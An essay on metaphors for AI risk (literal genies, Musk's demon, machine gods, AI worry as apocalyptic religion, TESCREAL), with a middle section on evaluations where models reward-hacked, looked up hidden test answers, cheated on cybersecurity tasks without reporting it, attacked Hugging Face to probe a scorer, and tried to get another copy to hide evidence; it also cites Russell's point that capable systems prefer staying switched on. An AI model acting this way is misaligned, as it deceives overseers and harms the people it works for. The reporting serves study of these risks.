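| 81 | 19 | 9,000 | 3,269 | 12,269 |
| 99 | 1 | 9,950 | 750 | 10,700 |
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The owner does best with 64 hours on bottles and 36 on cleaning. A system that maximises only bottles will spend all 100 hours on them. Moving the last hour from cleaning to bottles adds only 50 bottles and loses the owner cleaning worth 750, but the objective leaves out the river, so the system will give up cleaning for any gain in bottles.

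Russell's statement needs the word "often" because a system has reason to sacrifice the variable its owner forgot only when doing so improves the one he mentioned. If the cleaners couldn't operate the bottling machines, the system would gain nothing by taking them off cleaning. But a more capable system may find new ways to sacrifice one variable for the other, such as selling the cleaning equipment to buy another bottling machine.

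The form of the order also matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is likely to be true when a system pushes a variable to an unusual value, but less obviously so when it only has to reach a plausible one. An order for 8,000 bottles takes 64 hours and leaves 36 free for cleaning, although it gives the system no reason to clean. But if the owner asks the system to make as certain as possible of 8,000 bottles, it is maximising again. It will use all 100 hours, because machines break down and every spare bottle adds a little certainty.

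Russell's argument doesn't depend on the genie, so it still works when stated literally. But it doesn't show that real AI systems maximise any objective to the exclusion of everything else, and many critics of Premise 1 doubt that they do.

### Musk's demon

In October 2014, Elon Musk said at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out.

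Musk's comparison differs from the bottle factory because no choice of words makes a demon safe, whereas the factory's owner can correct his mistake by adding the river to the objective. Musk's story is about whether anything can contain the demon, so it belongs with Premise 3. It also assumes that the demon is hostile, which none of the three premises does. Someone who took the comparison at face value would refuse to summon the demon at all, but Musk helped found OpenAI a year later and founded xAI in 2023.

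Russell gives a reason why a system without malice might still behave somewhat like a demon. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him as saying that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and gain resources, because both help it succeed at its task. A bottle factory, for example, makes no bottles while it is switched off. Yudkowsky's device had a similar reason for killing the man who reached for the button. An owner facing such a system might not care whether it hated him, but the engineers should, because correcting an indifferent system's goal could end its resistance, while a hostile system would have to be contained.

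### Whether language models are literal genies

One objection to these metaphors is that today's AI systems don't take people literally. Someone who asks a chatbot to get their mother out of a burning building will probably be told to call the fire brigade, even if they word the request badly. A chatbot that could grant Midas's wish might first ask whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. He thought this should make people at MIRI more optimistic about alignment.

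They reply that understanding an intention differs from acting on it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to produce children and still use contraceptives. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, put the point in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett reads that essay as saying that the genie does care about the objective its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it.

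The two sides also disagree about what MIRI used to say. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay was about how complicated those values are, and so about how much a developer would have to get an AI to want.

Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected AI to lack understanding, but he says it treated two tasks as hard, writing down an objective that captures what people value and getting a machine to pursue it. He cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares showed the Mickey Mouse cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty Soares listed was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett argues that the first task has become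 much easier if developers can now ask a model whether an outcome is good and get roughly the answer an average person would give.

Both seem to be right about the texts they cite. Yudkowsky's device isn't an AI and can't read English, so his example wasn't about failing to understand a sentence. But a listener could fairly have concluded from Soares's talk that much of the danger came from leaving things out of the objective, and language models have reduced that danger. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such good language ability so early. The timing matters because if machines understood people only once they were already dangerous, developers would have to write the objective without their help.

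Barnett's solution has a weakness. A model that judges outcomes as well as an average person still makes many mistakes, and a second system that maximises the model's approval is likely to exploit them, as some of El and Zou's models did with their simulated audience.

The harder question is whether models act on what they understand. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks the simplest explanation of GPT-4's good behaviour is that its training carried over to new situations, not that it was predicting human morality while pursuing a different goal. He concedes this doesn't show that smarter systems will be easy to align. Researchers could test his explanation by checking what models do when the intended behaviour no longer gets the best score.

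### Models that exploit their scoring

Developers train many models by rewarding them. When a model is learning to program, for example, software tests its code, and training reinforces the behavior that produced passing code. A model that gets the reward without doing the task is "reward hacking". In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models exploited faults in the scoring or set-up of their tasks. They did this even though they could tell that users didn't want it and disavowed such strategies when asked. This finding supports MIRI's reply, at least for those tasks.

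A year later, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Sometimes the model found out what the hidden tests or the expected answer contained instead of solving the problem. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

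The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often.

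AISI's results also make Bensinger's title less apt. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and didn't reliably report it afterwards. A model that breaks a rule without writing any reasoning about it may be ignoring the rule or repeating a habit that training rewarded. AISI says "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive.

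Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, favours the second explanation. Gui gave coding models unfamiliar problems whose answers couldn't leak. Nearly all the models looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut", acquired in training environments where the answers did leak, and not a sign of intelligence. If so, better training environments might remove it, but models would still look for the answers if the leak were closed only after training.

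The amount of reward training seems to matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, but an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares that rate with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reward training. The Outcome Pump example would suggest this difference. Training on human writing makes ordinary human responses likely, and strong rewards can then favour a rare response that scores better. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and the survey warns against pooling rates from different tests.

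The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most dramatic case. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting their message board, the agents had a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answer keys. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get past.

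These cases support the part of the folk tale that Russell made precise. The agents pursued a passing score, which didn't depend on whether Hugging Face's computers stayed secure. They compromised that security to get a clue about the scorer, and they could do so without anyone wanting the damage.

The apprentice's broom carries out its order exactly, but many of the AI models caught cheating disobeyed theirs. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI's definition of cheating includes shortcuts that the rules explicitly ban, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined an attack after recognising that it was outside their task. These models followed neither their instructions nor the intent behind them, and instead did whatever they expected the scorer to accept. Russell's argument still applies if "objective" means what training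 has led a system to pursue, which may differ from the instructions it receives. Careful wording, the usual moral of a genie story, is therefore only part of the remedy, and developers also have to correct what they reward.

An experiment with small puzzles comes closer to the original tale. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers showed models their reward but hid some safety objectives. Without any special training, the models scored well on the reward and worse on the hidden objectives, and some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the puzzle. How much this counts against the models depends on whether a sensible person would have guessed the hidden objectives.

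The demon metaphor has less support. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol looks somewhat worse, because the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that most of the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

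## Superintelligence described as a god

People who call a superintelligence a god usually mean that nobody could control it, whereas the man in Musk's story expects to control the demon he summons. Taken literally, the word "god" also implies four things that "very capable" does not: the system can do anything, it knows everything, it is the only one, and it has a settled attitude towards humanity, whether loving or hostile. These are roughly the attributes of the Christian God, but not of every god. Zeus, for example, had rivals, and other gods could fool him.

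### Four attributes, taken literally

Computer scientists have proved that no machine could know everything. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that there are problems no computer can solve. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that even solvable problems can be arbitrarily hard (see Williams's 2022 tribute, *Juris Hartmanis (1928-2022)*).

Suppose a superintelligence tries to open a file locked with a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The best quantum method for a blind search takes roughly the square root of the number of steps, which at the same speed comes to about ten trillion years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, warns in his blog's tagline that quantum computers wouldn't solve such problems instantly by trying every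 solution in parallel, a point he discussed in an interview with The Texas Orator (2024).

These figures assume a brute-force attack, though. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break such keys, and an attacker who can't break the encryption can bribe someone who holds the key.

Weather is hard to predict because small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the air a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. A superintelligence would probably have similar trouble predicting elections and stock markets, where people also react to the predictions. But it may not need to see far ahead, just as a driver who can't predict the traffic an hour from now can still get home by reacting to it.

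Physical delays would limit a superintelligence's power, just as Amodei's geniuses would still have to wait for drug trials. If thinking takes up a share *t* of a project, even instantaneous thought can speed the project up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *t*). A piece of software that is 90 per cent thinking could be ready up to ten times as fast, but a project that is mostly building or testing would hardly speed up at all. A superintelligence might therefore seem almost godlike at programming but quite ordinary at building chip factories, unless it found ways to manage with fewer experiments. These delays give some support to critics of Premise 3, but they would do less to slow a cyberattack, which requires hardly any construction.

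The idea of a single god also fits the present industry badly. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all train their own leading models, and so do several Chinese companies. One system could still end up without rivals if its developer gained a lead that nobody could close, and many copies could behave like one system if they shared a fault. Both possibilities need evidence, which people who speak of "the" machine god tend not to give.

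The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and a chapter on the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, published by Urbanomic, quotes it. If Bostrom is right, nobody can infer from a superintelligence's intelligence that it would be good or cruel, whereas a believer may infer that God is good because God is wise. A superintelligence's goals would depend on how people trained it. Present models don't seem to have very settled attitudes, since METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often they cheat.

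A superintelligence would therefore lack at least two of the four attributes, and perhaps all of them. But the basic argument requires only that a system can outdo the people trying to correct it, and Cortés did something similar without being omniscient.

### Aaronson and the Navier–Stokes equations

Aaronson spent years correcting people who got overexcited about quantum computers, so his views on AI carry some weight. In September 2025, he wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper well (quoted in Willison, 2025). By August 2026, he acknowledged that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (Aaronson, 2026). In the same post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he wondered whether he would want the answers to the great problems if getting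 them meant the end of mathematics as something people do.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Aaronson responded with a post called "The Age of Wonders and Terrors". He granted that warnings about AI sound like an apocalyptic religion, but said that people now only had to believe the front-page news. He wrote that accepting the "coming machine god" after this result was like "accepting Jesus after he's returned to earth on the gleaming cloud". He called it "the epistemic bare minimum", the least a sensible person should believe.

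Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that the equations describing it break down after a finite time, for instance by giving an infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. In *Transformation*, a column for Quanta, Kakaes writes that 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found a blow-up.

A day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. He worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and used that company's models. Scientific American reports that they confirmed the Euler proof with Lean, a program that checks each logical step. That check did not cover OpenAI's proof. The Clay Institute normally waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize,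 so its verdict on Navier–Stokes could not have come in 2026.

Both results also concern "forced" flow, in which something outside keeps pushing the fluid. The prize rules allow a smooth force, which is presumably why Quanta counted the problem as resolved. But a blow-up under an outside force doesn't settle whether a fluid left to itself can blow up. The result doesn't make the weather easier to predict, and Plus Magazine reassured its readers that planes would not fall out of the sky, because the result doesn't affect the situations in which engineers use the equations.

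Even if the proof is entirely correct, it is evidence of skill in only one field, which suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, so a system can fail thousands of times at little expense. The agents also built on a long programme of human research. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen that the outside force might be enough to break the equations, and Buckmaster took up their approach about a year before the announcement.

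Aaronson's case is stronger as an argument about the speed of progress. In 2025 AI could only help a stuck researcher, but by most accounts it was helping to settle famous problems a year later. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complains that whenever he was ready to write about the subject, something massive happened and delayed him. Anyone who thought superintelligence was centuries away ought to reconsider. But fast progress is a reason to expect very capable systems sooner, and Aaronson's phrase implies more than that.

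In November, Alpöge also said he believed that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams, which described the claim as unverified, also reported a warning from Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That number is hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed unit. Wang also asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. People who think of superintelligence as a god can easily make that assumption, because a god would arrive whether or not people wanted him to, but a superintelligence will exist only if somebody builds it.

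### Farrell's reply

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, answered Aaronson in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He argues that every metaphor leaves out information, and that the god metaphor leaves out what people most need. In his view, once people accept that a "Machine Jesus" is coming, they care only about whether he will bring paradise or destruction. Farrell points out that *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* predict much the same superhuman AI and differ mainly in whether it shares human goals. He also mentions a planned NPR podcast called "Machine Gods".

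The week of the Navier–Stokes announcement supports him. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of serious misconduct, and mathematicians argued about who deserved the credit. Those are questions about people and companies, and a person watching the sky for a god might easily miss them. Farrell quotes a guest post by the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who had written most of it before the news. Guillen thinks mathematicians should greet a new idea from a language model with communal pride, because people have always relied on shared ways of handling more information than any individual could. (Farrell himself prefers to treat AI as a social and cultural technology.)

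Farrell is less fair to the people who use the metaphor. Amodei expects something close to a machine god and still lists terrorism, dictatorship and unemployment among his worries. Much of *AI 2040* is about chips and inspections. Aaronson's own post asks whether people will succeed in directing AI's power, although people don't usually expect to direct a god.

Farrell then sets out three conditions under which alignment would be an obvious worry:

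1. Greater than human intelligence is possible.
2. High intelligence is effectively impossible without strong intentionality, meaning, roughly, aims of one's own.
3. Present AI architectures lead to a superintelligence that can turn to any subject.

He rates the first as extremely likely and the other two as very unlikely, multiplies the three probabilities and gets a very low number. He gives no figures, but 95, 10 and 10 per cent, for example, would multiply to about 1 per cent.

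The risk doesn't require his condition about intention. Intelligence may be possible without aims, just as cars can run without radios. But nearly all cars have radios because buyers want them, and developers may likewise build systems that pursue aims because customers want work done without supervision. Premise 1 depends on whether some superintelligence would keep pushing towards an outcome its makers did not intend, not on whether all intelligence must work that way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept at it for most of a day, whether or not they had real intentions.

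The risk doesn't strictly require present architectures either. If they fall short, a later design might succeed, and the problem would come later. The following sums use invented probabilities to show how much these two changes matter:

| What has to be true | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell's three conditions | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 | About 1% |
| Present designs reach superintelligence, and it pursues aims | 0.10 × 0.80 | 8% |
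| Some design eventually reaches it, and it pursues aims | 0.50 × 0.80 | 40% |

None of these is the chance of a catastrophe, which would also require the aims to be harmful and people to fail to correct them.

Farrell multiplies the three probabilities, though he calls the conditions "somewhat inter-related". Multiplying them is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they are not. If present architectures lead to superintelligence, greater than human intelligence must be possible, so the 10 per cent for architectures already includes that condition. Counting it again changes little, because Farrell thinks it nearly certain. The link between intention and architecture matters more. If intelligence does require strong intention, someone who thinks language models have none might lower the chance that they lead to superintelligence from 10 per cent to 2, and the product would fall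 to about 0.2 per cent. Someone who thinks training already gives them aims might instead raise it to 50 per cent, for a product of nearly 5 per cent.

Farrell's main argument still holds after these corrections, because it depends more on uncertainty than on the product. He reasonably says that he may be wrong, and that if the sceptics might be right, people should also be asking other questions. A small chance of permanently losing control would still justify a good deal of work on alignment. Farrell leans towards those who want to slow AI down, and he does not dismiss regulation.

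### American and Chinese images of AI

Aaronson and Farrell both invoke Jesus, which suggests that the god in this argument belongs to a particular culture. In a New Scientist article summarised by the Russian site 72news.ru, the writer Annalee Newitz argues that the idea of superintelligence, as Bostrom popularised it, repeats a Christian picture in which an all-powerful God rules through a class of priests. In this view, Western pessimists and enthusiasts resemble sects disputing God's intentions, and their images end up in policy.

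The Chinese science fiction writer Chen Qiufan has worked for Baidu and Google and co-wrote *AI 2041* with the former president of Google China, according to *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling* (Haime, 2022). He told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God and that its deities are more like powerful neighbours with official duties, so people tend to imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, an assistant or a family member. In his view, Americans ask who will save or condemn them, while the Chinese ask whether they will miss the next industrial revolution as they missed an earlier one.

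The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* gives some historical support for this by tracing Chinese attitudes to AI partly to the role of science and technology in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. But the contrast has exceptions on both sides. *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Chen, who founded the Chinese company Shanda, wants humanity to bind itself to machine intelligence so that a new "God" will carry people within it when it awakens. When President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he is worrying about coming second rather than about salvation.

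Surveys confirm that attitudes to AI differ between countries, but they don't confirm the religious explanation. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the figure for Indonesia was 80 per cent, and most Indonesians are Muslims, who believe in one almighty God. Fast economic growth might explain the optimism in China and Indonesia better than theology. Ipsos didn't ask whether people pictured AI as a god or a bureaucrat, so its results are only indirect evidence.

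Chen's image of neighbours with official duties fits the present AI market better than a single god does, because there are several neighbours and each has limited powers. But the image may make AI seem safer than it is, because officials can exceed their duties, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States should call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to change older regulations or contracts. The White House's *Fact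 Sheet* (2026) says the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of today's systems, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, and doesn't claim that anyone has built a superintelligence in the usual sense. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the full text. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI* summarises the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". This excludes a god, whose objectives nobody defines, but would probably include a program that recommends films.

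*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. The order does give Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. A broader or narrower definition could change which products existing AI laws cover.

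Trump's public statements go further than the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and might face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The newspaper describes the renaming as part of an attempt to repair AI's poor reputation with voters. If so, the name was an odd choice, because Representative Casar and Senator Sanders had introduced a bill in November to ban superintelligence.

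Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president's new name for AI was already a technical term. The name now refers to two very different things, and this has begun to cause confusion. When Common Dreams reported Wang's warning about superintelligence, it had to explain that he didn't mean the president's word for AI. The White House has also applied "super intelligence" to America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services.

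Bad arguments become easier to make in both directions. Someone could say that super intelligence already answers questions about passports without hurting anybody, so fears of superintelligence are exaggerated. Someone else could say that the government has admitted superintelligence is here. Neither argument works once the speaker says which of the two things they mean.

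## AI risk described as an apocalyptic religion, and the Antichrist argument

Some people call a superintelligence a god, while other critics compare those who worry about it to a sect waiting for the end of the world. Aaronson agrees that there is a resemblance but thinks it is irrelevant. The investor Peter Thiel has warned in lectures that people who fear AI could help to bring about the rule of the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition takes over the world shortly before it ends.

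### Geraci and Singler on apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made an academic version of this comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular science books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, interviewed roboticists and users of the virtual world Second Life, and compared their hopes with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found much the same features in both. Geraci did not ask whether the basic argument about losing control of a superintelligence depends on each feature, so the last column below adds that.

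| Feature | Ancient texts | AI books | Does the basic argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world split in two | Good against evil | Minds against mortal bodies | No |
| Unhappiness with the present | The faithful suffer under empires | Bodies age and brains forget | No |
| A perfect new world, soon | The kingdom of God | Intelligence fills the universe | No |
| New bodies | Resurrection | Minds copied into machines | No |

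The likeness is therefore closest for people like Kurzweil, who look forward to living forever. Someone who accepts the three premises may expect only disaster from superintelligence and hope to prevent it, whereas the ancient believers Geraci describes could not prevent the end and mostly longed for it. Geraci argued that the technologists' promises shape the wider culture and help robotics win prestige and funding. He did not set out to show that the technologists were wrong.

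The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who expect superintelligence, both online and at their meetings. Her "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism" (2019) describes both hope and despair among them. In an earlier article, she discussed Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. She compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite.

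Singler has also collected tweets in which people say they have been "blessed by the algorithm", for example when a website shows their work to a large audience. So people who don't belong to any AI movement also use religious language about computers. Her findings and Geraci's are good evidence of how people imagine AI, but their methods could not show what an AI will do.

### "Religion 2.0"

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known hostile version of this comparison in a talk to web developers in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He calls the belief a clever way for atheists to have a religion, because they can imagine building a God instead of starting with one. He says believers imagine an AI that is all-powerful, all-knowing and either kind or a devil, and that they feel they must act at once and need money. He also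 counts four ways a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including rebuilding the dead from other people's memories of them.

Cegłowski distinguishes two ways of judging a strange idea. If people in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years, someone taking the inside view listens to their arguments and might find them irrefutable. Someone taking the outside view notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski says he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home from the airport and arrive terrified of UFOs, so he knows how easily a good talker can persuade him.

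This worry is reasonable, and it matters most when false arguments would persuade a listener almost as often as true ones. Suppose he starts by giving a strange idea a 1 per cent chance of being true. If 90 per cent of true arguments and 60 per cent of false ones would persuade him, being persuaded should raise his estimate only to about 1.5 per cent. If only 5 per cent of false arguments would persuade him, it should rise to about 15 per cent. The outside view is therefore more useful to people who can't check the arguments than to those who can. It also applies to funny talks against AI risk. Cegłowski tells a story about a joke-writing robot so funny that everyone who hears it dies laughing, and admits that the story is a caricature meant to vaccinate his audience.

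He also argues on the merits, and those arguments have aged unevenly:

- **Hawking's cat.** Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat but couldn't have talked one into a carrier, so a clever machine might not get its way with people. This supports the critics of Premise 3, though cats don't understand offers of money and people do.
- **The emus.** In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were eating farmers' wheat. But the government later paid bounties, and hunters killed tens of thousands, so the birds' victory lasted only until people tried something else.
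- **Bad engineering.** People can't build a secure webcam, so they won't manage to build a perfectly moral machine. This is an argument for worrying about AI unless bad engineering also prevents anyone from building a superintelligence.
- **No experiments.** In 2016 he could fairly say that nobody could test any of this. Evaluators such as METR and the AI Security Institute now measure how often models cheat.

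A newer attack, published in the online magazine The Hinternet in November 2025, compares Yudkowsky and Soares to Emanuel Swedenborg, the eighteenth-century mystic whom Kant mocked for seeing spirits. Its writer admits that he has tried and failed to forget that the two come from the community that produced Roko's basilisk. He then argues that whether an AI really wants anything matters for prediction, while Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this as a question about words. His argument is an objection to Premise 1 and doesn't depend on the religious comparison.

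### TESCREAL

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres offer a more political version in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will transform human beings. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists try to give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

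Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They say these movements drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence, including among people who warn against it. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so companies should build tools with a defined purpose.

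In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to Torres's earlier writing, arguing that the acronym joins unlike groups into a single plot. Ozy Brennan's "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024) also objects to treating the seven as one ideology. These objections have some merit, because the label covers both Kurzweil, who is eager for superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about influence. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, won early backing from Thiel after approaching him around a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised.

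Whether their claim about testing is right doesn't depend on this history, and many people who fear superintelligence would accept the claim.

### From resemblance to falsehood

Rejecting a claim because of its origin rather than the evidence is the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, but correlation still works. Resemblance to religion is also a poor reason to reject a claim. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny beginning, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Despite the resemblance, the theory gained support in 1965, when astronomers reported radiation left over from the early universe.

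Cegłowski gives an example that counts against his own argument. In Idle Words, he imagines sending a modern chemistry book to the alchemists, who dreamed of turning base metals into gold. They would learn that people can now do this, though the gold is radioactive, and that stars constantly turn elements into one another. He says modern physics would sound to them like pure mysticism.

The origin of a belief does matter when it shows that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. If somebody believes in AI doom only because their friends do, their belief is no evidence for it. One sign of this would be that believers never concede a point, but some do, as Bensinger did about how soon machines would understand language. Even if every believer were irrational, that would not count against the three premises, because other people could still examine them.

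### The record of failed predictions

A better argument than the comparison with religion is that earlier apocalyptic predictions failed. Followers of the medieval abbot Joachim of Fiore expected the Antichrist in 1260, as Thiel and Sam Wolfe mention in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Jesus to return on 22 October 1844. Scientists have made wrong predictions too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

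Yudkowsky has also made a prediction that failed. Ben Garfinkel writes in "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates" (2022) that in 1999, at about age 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular machines by 2010 and thought they would probably wipe out humanity.

If 200 prophecies of doom have failed and none has come true, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one comes true at 1 in 202. The result depends on what one counts. A prophecy based on the Book of Daniel and a forecast based on crop yields use different methods, so the failure of one is little evidence against the other. Someone else could count the other human species, such as the Neanderthals, that were still alive when our own spread across the world. None of them survives as a separate species, so on that count the arrival of a more capable rival looks deadly. Neither list is obviously the right one to use.

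The record justifies asking for more than a plausible story, particularly from people who have told one before, and checking their smaller predictions. People who warned about AI expected capable systems to exploit flaws in their objectives, and tests since 2025 have found many that do. Some of them also expected that it would be hard to get a machine to understand ordinary human intentions, but this turned out to be easier than they expected.

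### Whether anybody could record a success

One reply is that the record could not be different, because nobody would be alive to count a prediction of human extinction that had come true. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argue that it leads people to underestimate risks that would have killed them.

Cegłowski's talk opens with the physicists who, before the first atomic test in 1945, asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and calculated that it wouldn't. He tells his audience that they know the physicists were right because they are all sitting there. But they would also be sitting there if the physicists had been careless and lucky. He then gives a better reason for trusting the physicists, which is that they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

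The reply is only partly right, because survival can still be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and hears them all miss. He couldn't have noticed being dead, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas makes a broadly similar argument against the anthropic shadow in a 2024 paper. Suppose humanity has survived ten alleged threats, and someone initially thought it equally likely that each carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction or that none carried any. The chance of surviving all ten was 35 per cent if the threats were real and 100 per cent if they weren't. An ordinary calculation therefore lowers the probability that they were real from 50 to 26 per cent. Someone who thinks survival carries no information would leave it at 50 per cent.

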